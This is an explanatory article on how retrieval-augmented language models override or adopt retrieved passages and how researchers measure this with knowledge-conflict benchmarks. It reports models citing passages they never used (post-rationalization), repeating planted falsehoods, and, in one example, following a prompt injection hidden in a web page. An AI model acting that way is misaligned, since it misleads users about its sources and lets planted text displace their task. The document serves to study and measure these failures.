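# How language models ignore or override retrieved text, and how this is measured

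## How retrieval works and what it means to bypass it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a search component. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes its output one word, or piece of a word, at a time. In RAG, the search component first fetches passages that seem relevant to the question, and the model receives them together with it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted systems whose knowledge people could revise and inspect. Replacing a document takes far less work than retraining a model, and a reader can look up the source. Chatbots that search the web and office assistants that search a company's files work the same way.

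Both advantages depend on the passages shaping the answer, and sometimes they do not. The model may instead answer from facts it learned in training. A passage may also contain planted text that redirects the model, or the search may have fetched the wrong passages.

### From question to answer

John Ternus took over from Tim Cook as chief executive of Apple on September 1, 2026, after Cook's 15 years in the post (ABC News, *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook*, 2026). Suppose someone now asks a RAG system who runs Apple, and its language model finished training some months before the change.

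Much of the work happens before the question arrives. The operator cuts a collection of documents into short passages; Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content (768 numbers in their system). When the question comes in, a second encoder turns it into a list of the same length. The similarity score of a question q and a passage p is the dot product of the two lists:

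sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The system scores each passage by multiplying the numbers in matching positions of the question's and passage's embeddings and adding up the results. For example, with invented embeddings of three numbers each, a question at (2, 1, 0) and an article about Ternus's appointment at (3, 1, 0) score 6 + 1 + 0 = 7, while an article about iPhone prices at (1, 0, 4) scores 2. The system ranks the passages by score and keeps the top k, where k may be five or a hundred. The part that scores and selects passages is called the retriever. One that compares embeddings is a dense retriever, while older retrievers match keywords.

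Karpukhin and colleagues trained their encoders on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that the right passage would score above the others. This training lets a dense retriever match a question about the "bad guy" in a film to a passage about its "villain", which a keyword search would probably miss. But the score measures only a learned resemblance, not whether a passage is true or up to date, so a 2019 profile of Tim Cook may well score as high as the news of Cook's successor.

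Next, software assembles the prompt, the full text that the model receives. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) used a typical prompt, with five numbered passages, the question, and instructions to answer only from the passages, end each sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain enough information. The model then writes its answer.

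The original design makes it easy to see where the model's own knowledge comes in. In one of two versions that Lewis and colleagues tested, the probability of an answer y to a question x is roughly

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top passages z. The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage. The second is the probability that the model gives to the answer once it has that passage, and it depends on θ, the weights that training left in the model. A passage shifts these probabilities. It does not rule out answers that appear nowhere in it. Lewis and colleagues saw this at work when their system wrote quiz questions about Ernest Hemingway. After the first word of a book title, the output no longer depended much on any particular document, and the same generator with no retrieval at all could complete "The Sun" as "The Sun Also Rises". Present systems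 usually put all the passages into one prompt instead of summing over them, but the weights still contribute to every word.

### Memory, conflict and the closed-book probe

A model's parametric knowledge, or "memory", is what it can answer from its weights alone. A closed-book probe tests this by asking the question without a passage. The model in the example would answer "Tim Cook". The passage supports "John Ternus", so this is a knowledge conflict, meaning that the passage supports a different answer from the closed-book one. The model has overridden the passage if it still answers "Tim Cook" when given the passage, and has adopted the passage's answer if it answers "John Ternus".

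In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) developed the probe into a procedure. They collected closed-book answers and discarded those that were correct or did not contradict the passage, such as answers that were merely too broad. They then asked the remaining questions again with the passage supplied. For example, a model answered from memory that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the document gave the disease as cholera. The new answer could match the document, repeat the old error, or be wrong in a different way. New errors were far more common than repeated ones. The three main models, all from 2023, repeated their wrong answer from memory in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the dataset.

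A single closed-book answer is weak evidence of what a model has stored, because rewording the question may change the answer. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) therefore counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it under several phrasings and also rejected the alternative. They distrusted simple yes-or-no checks because models tend to agree with whatever the user asserts.

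This instability is itself a kind of conflict. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey of the field, separate three kinds:

- Context-memory conflict: a passage contradicts the model's memory, as in the Apple example.
- Inter-context conflict: the passages contradict each other. An August 2026 article gives Cook as chief executive and a September article gives Ternus.
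- Intra-memory conflict: the model gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces this mainly to contradictions in the training data.

The scheme is still in use, but the word "memory" can mislead in newer work on AI agents. There it often refers to notes that the system saves and later puts back into the prompt, which makes them context. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats a clash between an agent's saved notes and its stored procedures as an inter-context conflict.

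Context-memory conflict has attracted the most research, but it may be rare in practice. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a lecture on work at the University of Copenhagen, Augenstein (2025) reported that such conflicts are rare in the text that retrievers actually return, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effects. A high override rate on a test made up entirely of conflicts therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model overrides retrieved text in ordinary use.

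### Where the passages can fail to determine the answer

The retriever may miss the right passage. In 2020, the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues placed a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 59.1% for keyword search. For more than a fifth of the questions, the model would have had no passage to read the answer from. Retrievers have improved since, but none can find a passage that is not in the collection. For example, an index built in August 2026 contains no report of Ternus taking office. A retriever may also favor documents for features unrelated to relevance, which researchers call retrieval bias.

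When the retrieved passages lack the answer, the model can still answer from memory. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved document contained the answer. It may have inferred some of these answers from clues in the documents, so the figure is an upper limit on what memory contributed.

Even when the prompt contains the right passage, the model may override it and tell the user that Tim Cook runs Apple. An instruction hidden in a passage may also displace the user's task, which is called prompt injection. For example, a web page about Apple might include an instruction for any AI system to recommend a certain shop, and the model might follow it.

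The remaining failure is harder to notice because the answer can be correct. The model answers from memory and then cites a passage that happens to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model that has memorized Berlin as the capital of Germany may cite a document that states this, and the citation looks the same as if the model had used the document. It may also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin". Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it.

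They tested this on Command R+, a model built for RAG, by copying a few words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asking again. When the passage was relevant to the question, the model now cited it in 57% of the cases in which the old statement reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model and counted every case, whether or not the statement reappeared. They got 9.1% to 14.8% on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 2.9% on a set drawn from the web. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited the cartoon. The 57% and the lower figures are hard to compare because the models and the ways of counting differ. Both tests show that a citation is poor evidence of where an answer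 came from, but not that the answers came from memory, since the passage with the real evidence stayed in the prompt throughout.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether a model's answer came from the passages or from its memory. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original date must have had it in memory. Across six models, the largest with about 15 billion parameters (small by current standards), this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as claims that came from the passages. A standard automatic check of whether the passages support a claim did no better than chance at telling the two apart. However,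 the rates depend on how far the false date is from the original. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century, so the test probably counts some claims for which the model would have used the passage if the false date had been more believable.

"Retrieval bypass" is a loose label for this family of failures, which researchers mostly study separately under other names. Here it means any case in which the supplied passages should determine the answer but do not. A retrieval miss alone does not count, because the passages do not contain the answer. It becomes a bypass if the model is instructed to use only the passages and answers from memory instead of declining. *MemoReason* (2026), which compares questions about factual documents with questions about fictitious counterparts, found a hint of this behavior with the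 factual documents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Prompt injection counts because the model treats text planted in a passage as a command rather than as evidence. An answer from memory that cites a passage the model did not use also counts, even if the answer is true.

### Following the passage and being right

The definition doesn't cover when the passages *should* determine the answer, which depends on the task. A summary should report what is in its source, so if an article gives the wrong name for Apple's chief executive, a faithful summary repeats that name, perhaps with a warning. But someone who asks who runs Apple wants the true answer, and a model helps them by rejecting a false passage.

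Sun and colleagues tested this dependence by using the same facts in different tasks. The model had to answer only from the passage, answer only from memory, or report both views. When GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, had to use memory alone, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8% with one that contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% with one that contradicted it plausibly. The questions came from datasets in which more than one answer is acceptable, so these scores measure how well the model kept to the source it was told to use, not whether its answers were true.

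Memory also matters when a passage doesn't contradict it. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out that a passage can also support what the model has in memory, supply a missing piece of it, or be irrelevant. They found that models tended to suppress their memory whenever a passage was present. GPT-4o, by now an old model, answered "unknown" to about half the questions that came with irrelevant text. A system trained never to depart from its passages would presumably do this more often.

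When a retrieved passage contradicts a model's memory on a factual question, the model can't tell from the disagreement alone whether to override the passage. Xu and colleagues name two main causes of this context-memory conflict, which are outdated training and misinformation in the retrieved text. The model should adopt the passage in the first case and override it in the second, but it needs more evidence, such as a date or a second source, to tell which case it is in.

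Two separate measurements follow from this. Context faithfulness is agreement between the answer and the supplied passage, whether or not the passage is true. Factual correctness is agreement between the answer and the world. In a knowledge conflict they combine as follows, with an invented false passage in the second row:

| | Model follows the passage | Model overrides the passage |
|---|---|---|
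| Passage true: "Apple's chief executive is John Ternus" | "John Ternus": faithful and correct | "Tim Cook": unfaithful and wrong |
| Passage false: "The capital of Germany is Munich" | "Munich": faithful but wrong (false adoption) | "Berlin": unfaithful but correct |

A test that supplies only true passages cannot distinguish a model that weighs evidence from one that copies whatever it is given, because both score perfectly. If all the passages are false, scoring answers for correctness rewards a model that always ignores the passage, while scoring them for faithfulness to the passage rewards one that always copies it.

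Context faithfulness is also a weaker condition than Wallat and colleagues' citation faithfulness, which requires that the document helped cause the answer. If the model's memory and the passage both give "Berlin", the answer agrees with the passage regardless of which one produced it. *IRB* (2026), a method for generating factuality tests, labels such cases "redundant", meaning that the model can answer correctly without help and the retriever has also found the right documents. Accuracy on these cases doesn't show which source the model used.

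The bottom right cell of the table holds only if the model's memory is correct. If the outdated model is given a false passage that names a third person as head of Apple, it will be wrong whether it follows the passage or overrides it.

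## Testing a model with passages that contradict its memory

Retrievers seldom return text that contradicts a model's memory, so researchers usually create the conflicts themselves. They take a question the model can answer from memory, change the answer in a passage, and see which answer the model gives. Most published rates of override and adoption come from some version of this test.

### The procedure

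1. Ask the question with no passage (the closed-book probe) and record the answer.
2. Keep the question only if the answer is correct.
3. Take a passage that contains the correct answer and replace that answer with a false one throughout, or write a new passage that supports the false answer.
4. Ask the question again with this passage, in a fresh conversation.
5. Label the new answer as the memory answer, the passage's answer, some other answer, or an abstention such as "I don't know".
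6. Count the labels and compute a score.

Step 2 keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly from memory, so the contradicting passage is always false, and the model is wrong whenever it adopts the passage's answer. Kortukov and colleagues instead kept the questions that the model got wrong, so following the document usually improved the answer. A low override rate means that the model usually follows the document, which is good in their test, but in the standard test it means that the model repeats false statements.

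Step 4 needs a fresh conversation because a model behaves differently when its earlier answer is in the context. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave recent models a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, followed by the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model's own closed-book answer was earlier in the conversation. That version of the prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, so the earlier answer may not explain the whole drop.

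### The original study

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues designed this test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) credits them with formally defining the conflict between a passage and a model's memory. One of the test's questions is who the United States fought in World War I. The original passage says that the country declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The researchers' software changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage, but the model still answered "Germany".

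The software picked out questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or location, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage. It could choose the replacement in four ways, shown here for a passage about Saint Peter guarding the gates of heaven:

- Corpus substitution uses another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as the fashion designer Mary Quant.
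- Type-swap substitution uses an answer of a different type, such as the United Nations, and so produces nonsense on purpose.
- Popularity substitution uses an entity of the same type with a chosen level of Wikipedia traffic, such as John Wayne.
- Alias substitution uses another name for the same entity, such as Simon Peter. It creates no conflict, so it shows how much an edit disturbs the model by itself.

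The models were versions of T5, a Google language model, with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained them specifically to answer questions from Natural Questions or NewsQA (a set of questions about news articles), not to be general chat assistants. Each Natural Questions item came with only the passage that a retriever ranked highest, which did not always contain the answer. Training on such items rewards a model for memorizing answers.

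Longpre and colleagues summarized the results in the memorization ratio,

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute. After corpus substitution, the model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and the model trained on NewsQA did so in up to 75%. Many of the remaining answers matched neither.

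The ratio depended heavily on whether the answer appeared in the training set. It was 29.5% on the training questions themselves, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers selected questions. They kept every question that the model answered correctly with the original passage, without running a closed-book test to check whether it had memorized the answer. A model could have taken "Germany" from that passage, and it would then have had no memorized answer to give when the passage was changed to "Taiwan".

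Larger models relied more on memory. On the training questions and on new questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. This trend doesn't extend to present systems, since GPT-5.5 almost always adopted the passage's answer. Models also ignored passages more when the passages used in training had contained the answer less often.

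The model kept its original answer more often for some kinds of substitution than for others. When the software replaced a date or number with a name, it did so at least 83% of the time on questions like those it had trained on. A second model, which could only copy a span of text from the passage, had a memorization ratio close to zero, as expected. But on at least 15% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, it gave an answer that matched neither the original nor the substitute. The harmless alias substitutions also led T5 to such an answer at least 15% of the time.

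To reduce the model's reliance on memory, Longpre and colleagues retrained it on the original examples plus altered copies in which the substitute counted as the right answer. The copies enlarged the training set by about a quarter. On new questions with familiar answers, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy with unaltered passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on new questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions. The extra examples train a model to rely on its passage, which helps when its memory is out of date. Because the passages in those examples are false, the training should also make the model more likely to repeat false claims from a passage. The researchers noted that reliance on memory may give a model some protection against planted falsehoods.

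### What the memorization ratio leaves out

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly from memory. Given altered passages, it repeats its memory answer for 120 questions, gives the passage's answer for 680 and gives some other answer for 200. Its memorization ratio is 120 / (120 + 680) = 15%. The ratio leaves out the 200 other answers, so subtracting it from 100% overstates how often the model followed the passage, which was 68% of the time. A model with 12 memory answers, 68 passage answers and 920 others would also have a ratio of 15%.

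The excluded answers can include abstentions, which may be a sensible response to a suspicious passage, and invented answers, which never are. When Longpre and colleagues inspected 40 of the "other" answers that followed corpus substitution, nearly half were invented. For example, an altered passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" (it means "the crazy chicken"), and the model answered "the oiled bird". A report that gives all the counts, not just the ratio, lets readers see such differences.

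The ratio also misses changes in probability that don't change the model's answer. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that lowers the probability of the model's answer from 95% to 51%. The answer stays the same, so the ratio counts the passage as having no effect.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that use the probabilities themselves. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q about a particular entity is

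ψ(c, q) = Σ_a p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. p(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer given the context c, and p(a | q) is the baseline probability, averaged over all the contexts in the test. The score is zero if the context leaves the probabilities at their baseline, and it grows as the probabilities move away from that baseline. The score is in nats if the logarithms are natural.

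Suppose "Dublin" and "Rome" are the only possible answers to a question about the capital of Ireland, with baseline probabilities of 95% and 5%. A passage that moves them to 51% and 49% has a persuasion score of 0.51 · log(0.51/0.95) + 0.49 · log(0.49/0.05), or about 0.80 nats. One that moves them only to 94% and 6% scores about 0.001, and "Dublin" remains the model's most likely answer in both cases.

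The susceptibility score describes the question instead of the passage. It is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how likely each context is:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

A high value means that the model's answer to this question depends strongly on what text comes with it.

Du and colleagues computed the scores for six models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models. Their questions covered 122 relations, such as the capital of a country, with 50 real and 50 invented entities for each. They paired every question with 600 short contexts, some plain ("The capital of X is Y"), some assertive ("definitely") and some negated. For open-ended questions, contexts that mentioned the entity were more persuasive than unrelated ones in at least 95% of the relations. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real entities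 were less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations.

The new scores capture differences that the memorization ratio misses. Susceptibility for open-ended questions was low when a model mostly kept its memory answers, but ranged from low to high when it rarely kept them. The ratio can be low either because the model dropped a strongly memorized answer or because it never had the answer.

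However, both scores measure only how far the probabilities move, so a passage that strengthens the memorized answer can also raise them. Du and colleagues suspect that this happened with their yes-or-no questions, where the original answer was always "yes" and susceptibility tended to rise with the memorization ratio. They also approximated each answer by the first word or word piece that the model would write, so "New York" and "New Delhi" might look identical. They then checked persuasion scores against the model's written answers. In 59% of the open-ended question types, but only 34% of the yes-or-no types, contexts that the model followed scored significantly higher than those it did not follow.

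The scores are also slow to compute, since each question needs hundreds of runs. Liu and colleagues replaced these runs with a mathematical estimate of how sensitive the answer probabilities are to small changes in the input, which was 70 times faster. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the estimate ranked open-ended questions much as the full calculation did (a correlation of 0.76), but agreed less well on yes-or-no questions (0.47). Under the estimate, famous entities appeared just as susceptible as obscure ones, contrary to what Du and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this result may be an error of the approximation.

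### Missing, contradictory and false passages

A false passage is only one of the difficulties a RAG system may meet. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, built a benchmark of 4,900 questions with three tasks:

- Unanswerable context (2,400 questions): a language model rewrote each passage so that it stayed on topic but no longer contained the answer. One passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpool or use public transit in 2015, but the question asks about 2009. The correct response is "unknown".
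- Inconsistent context (1,500 questions): two documents support different answers. One calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker and the other William Shakespeare. The correct response is "conflict".
- Counterfactual context (1,000 questions): a long passage presents invented evidence for a false answer to a multiple-choice question from school science. One argues that wood is magnetic, and the question asks why a tree branch floats. The correct response is "Wood is magnetic".

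All prompts instructed the model to use only the passage. Those for the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks also specified when to reply "unknown" or "conflict". To validate the inconsistent items, three crowd workers judged by majority vote whether each passage supported the intended answer and no other.

The researchers tested 18 models available by September 2024. Removing the answer from the passage lowered scores by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium had the largest drop, from 75.8% to 7.4%, because it nearly always answered anyway. On contradictory documents, OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged 89%, while the Phi-3 models averaged 6%.

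In the counterfactual task, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly from memory but scored only 47.5% when given the false passages, although people could find the intended answer in 95% of a sample. The second score counts the false answers that the passages support, so it measures how often GPT-4o gave those answers when told to rely on the passage. It doesn't show whether GPT-4o gave the true answer or a third one in the remaining cases.

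Ming and colleagues also found that adding the "conflict" instruction to ordinary questions with consistent passages lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85%. The benchmark is still used, though not always in full. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of large models, includes the 3,900 unanswerable and inconsistent items, which it links to legal work, but omits the counterfactual ones.

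A model can do well on unanswerable questions by declining too often. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each question with two nearly identical passages, only one of which contained the key information. They argue that most earlier tests change the question along with the passage, which makes the passage's effect hard to isolate. They measured over-answering, the share of questions a model answers when the passage is insufficient, and over-abstention, the share it declines when the passage is sufficient.

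Most of the 39 models tested answered too often. When it reasoned before replying, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 56.6% of the questions whose passages lacked enough information and declined only 2.1% of those whose passages had enough. Olmo-3-7B declined too often. It answered 12.2% of the first group and declined 48.4% of the second. A test made up only of unanswerable questions would rank Olmo far ahead of Qwen, even though Olmo declined almost half the questions it should have answered.

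Zhang and colleagues also recorded how often a model gave the correct answer when the passage didn't contain it. They call this internal knowledge leakage. It is a form of retrieval bypass because they had instructed the model to use only the passage.

### Mixing clean and misleading passages

Real searches often return true and false passages together, and this mixture affects how often a model keeps the answer it remembers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave GPT-4 two passages at a time. Its memorization ratio was 8.9% when both contradicted its memory and 65.4% when one of them supported it.

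*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) uses 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and gives the tested model three passages for each. The clean passages come from Wikipedia. A language model wrote the misleading ones, which contradict the correct answer in a confident, encyclopedic style. The prompt tells the tested model to choose the most reliable information if passages conflict.

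The main score covers only the questions that a model answers correctly closed-book. If W is the set of these questions and E_c is the subset that the model then gets wrong with passage mixture c, the score is

|E_c| / |W|

Yigit-Sert calls this the parametric override rate. The name can confuse, because it refers to the reverse of an override, with the passages displacing a correct memory answer. GPT-4o answered 74 of the 100 questions correctly closed-book, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, answered 49. They then lost the following shares of those answers:

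| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two clean, one misleading | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One clean, two misleading | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three misleading | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The loss with clean passages alone is surprisingly large. Three misleading passages added only 19 percentage points to it, bringing GPT-4o's total loss to 56.8%. Llama's results with two and three misleading passages differ by a single question.

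The clean passages may have caused errors because they were incomplete. Yigit-Sert found them by keyword search and kept only the first three or four sentences of each, and the protocol includes no check that the remaining text contained the answer. The confidence ratings are consistent with this. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), and GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three misleading passages than with three clean ones. Since the maximum is 2, its wrong answers with clean passages averaged at most 0.4, so most of them were hedged. An answer that failed to state the correct fact also counted as wrong, so many of these errors were probably cautious or vague replies.

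Models often adopted the false claim when given misleading passages. One model answered from memory that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but changed its answer to 97 billion once two of the three passages it was given were misleading.

### What can spoil a test

A test overstates how often a model adopts a passage's answer if it includes questions the model couldn't answer from memory, since the model has no answer of its own to keep. A correct closed-book answer, given without a passage, may also be a lucky guess. Xie and colleagues had each model write a background text supporting its closed-book answer, then asked the question again with that text as the passage. Across eight models, 2.3% to 16.6% of the answers on their main dataset changed, and the researchers dropped those questions.

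Filtering leaves each model with a different set of questions. Xie and colleagues kept 9,544 for GPT-4 but 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model. The larger set presumably contains more obscure facts, so a difference between the two models' results may partly reflect the questions. Comparing models only on questions that passed the filter for both would avoid this. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), which tests conflicts in models that accept images, recommends reporting how many questions survive the filter in each category. For buildings, filtering greatly reduced the number of questions about anything except location, so results for those categories rest on few cases.

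Replacing only the answer in a passage can make a model seem more resistant to retrieved text than it is, because the remaining text may still support the original answer. When Xie and colleagues replaced "Washington D.C." with "London", the passage stated that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which the rest of the sentence supports. The models tested this way mostly adopted the false answer when ChatGPT wrote a whole new passage supporting it. Longpre and colleagues had judged 84% of their corpus substitutions to be fluent, but a grammatical sentence can still contain clues to the original answer. Coherence may not fully explain the difference, because the new passages also gave more evidence for the false answer, such as a royal palace and a government website to show that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of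 France.

Automatic labeling introduces further errors. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match, so "the astros" did not count as "the Houston Astros". They inspected 40 answers labeled "other" after corpus substitution, and eight were the memory answer or the passage's answer in different words. Jeripity Venkata instead searched for the expected answer anywhere in the response. This accepts more wordings, but a response such as "The passage says Taiwan, but the United States fought Germany" matches both answers.

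Xie and colleagues avoided the difficulty of labeling free-form answers by having the model choose between the answer from its memory, the passage's answer and "uncertain". But this format shows the model both candidate answers and prevents it from giving a wrong answer that matches neither. Another language model can label free-form answers, though such judges have their own biases.

Even with perfect labels, two tests can score the same answer in opposite ways because they define the correct answer differently. Suppose the model knows the true answer and every passage is false:

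| Model's response | Memorization ratio | FaithEval, counterfactual task | Yigit-Sert, three misleading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory answer (true) | Raises it | Wrong | Correct |
| Passage's answer (false) | Lowers it | Correct | Wrong |
| "I don't know" | Leaves it unchanged | Wrong | Wrong |

Ming and colleagues told the model to use only the passage, so they counted the passage's answer as correct. Yigit-Sert asked for the most reliable information and therefore counted the factually true answer as correct. Both answer keys fit their prompts, but the scores can't be combined, because a model that always copied the passage and one that always answered from a correct memory would both average about 50% across the two tests.

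## What makes a model keep its own answer or take the passage's

Override rates in published tests range from almost zero to more than 90%. The passage, the fact, the model and the wording of the prompt all affect the rate, so it means little without a description of the test.

Much of the evidence comes from two studies from 2026. In September, *Memory vs. Context?* repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick on 31 open models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The standard prompt is a false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the same fact. The researchers ran 47,299 of these prompts on capitals and roughly 1,900 on other subjects, such as who wrote a book or founded a company. The other study, by Jeripity Venkata in May, tested five chat models with similar sentences.

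### A fuller or more believable passage

*Memory vs. Context?* also replaced the single sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) that elaborated on the false claim. This raised the share of answers taken from the passage in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. In one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share rose from 39% to 97%. The smallest increases, about one point, were in GPT-2 models that already gave the passage's answer more than 90% of the time.

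The longer passage differs from the single sentence in length, among other things. To test the effect of length, the researchers inserted an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this alone raised the share of passage answers from 29% to 93%. But in other model families the same paragraph often lowered the share, by as much as 39 points, so length can't explain why the longer passage raised it in every model. Repetition may explain part of the increase, since a passage that elaborates on a claim will often restate it. The researchers tested repetition only on the Pythia family, where every model preferred the false answer in 85% to 97% of cases when the false sentence appeared twice.

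Giving the passage's answer doesn't prove that a model understood the passage. Given sentences like "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model still preferred answers like "London" to answers like "Warsaw" 97% of the time, about as often as without the "not". In the largest Pythia model, adding "not" reduced the share from 51% to 9%.

A claim that contradicts a model's memory seems to need more support than one that agrees with it. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages, one supporting its answer from memory and one contradicting it, and ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time. When they cut the contradicting passage down to the bare answer, this fell to 18.8%. Cutting down the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference.

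How far the passage's claim is from the original answer also matters. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) has 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, with altered answers in the source documents. Numbers were multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10, years were moved by up to a century, and names were replaced with slight, significant or absurd variants. The further the new value was from the original, the less often the models adopted it. For example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 20 mg (the reference answer is 30 mg). It adopted 45 mg when the document gave that dose, but kept its own answer when the document gave 300 mg.

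A model that rejects a passage's claim sometimes gives a new answer instead of the one it gave from memory. Without a document, GPT-4o answered that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv. Given a document that named his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", it answered "Simferopol", which is correct. It presumably inferred this from the distorted name or from the rest of the document.

Newer models also resist obvious falsehoods better than believable ones. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models in November, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health that all five reliably answered correctly. For each question, one language model picked the most believable wrong option, and another wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting it. The five tested models usually chose the article's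 answer, most often in psychology. But they usually kept the right answer when the passages came from FaithEval, whose false claims (such as that wood is magnetic) are easy to spot.

Luo and colleagues also found that, for every model, responses that pointed out the contradiction were much more likely to keep the memory answer. Detecting the conflict may help a model keep its own answer, or a model that is already going to reject the passage may be more likely to mention the conflict as the reason.

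### An earlier answer or a second passage in the prompt

The effect of an earlier answer varied widely among the five chat models that Jeripity Venkata tested. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, first with the false sentence alone and then with its own closed-book answer earlier in the conversation. The last two columns separate little-known facts from well-known ones, using the 150 subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and the 150 with the most, out of 450 in the test.

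| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

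(The discussion in the paper gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its table of results shows that this is the rate for obscure ones.)

The form of the earlier answer mattered. In another version, the user's message merely told GPT-5.5 what it had said before, and the model still gave the false answer 98.2% of the time. The rate dropped to 84.0% only when the earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation and the prompt included a notice that a new source disagreed. About a quarter of DeepSeek V3's responses matched neither candidate answer, so its low rate doesn't mean that it mostly kept its own.

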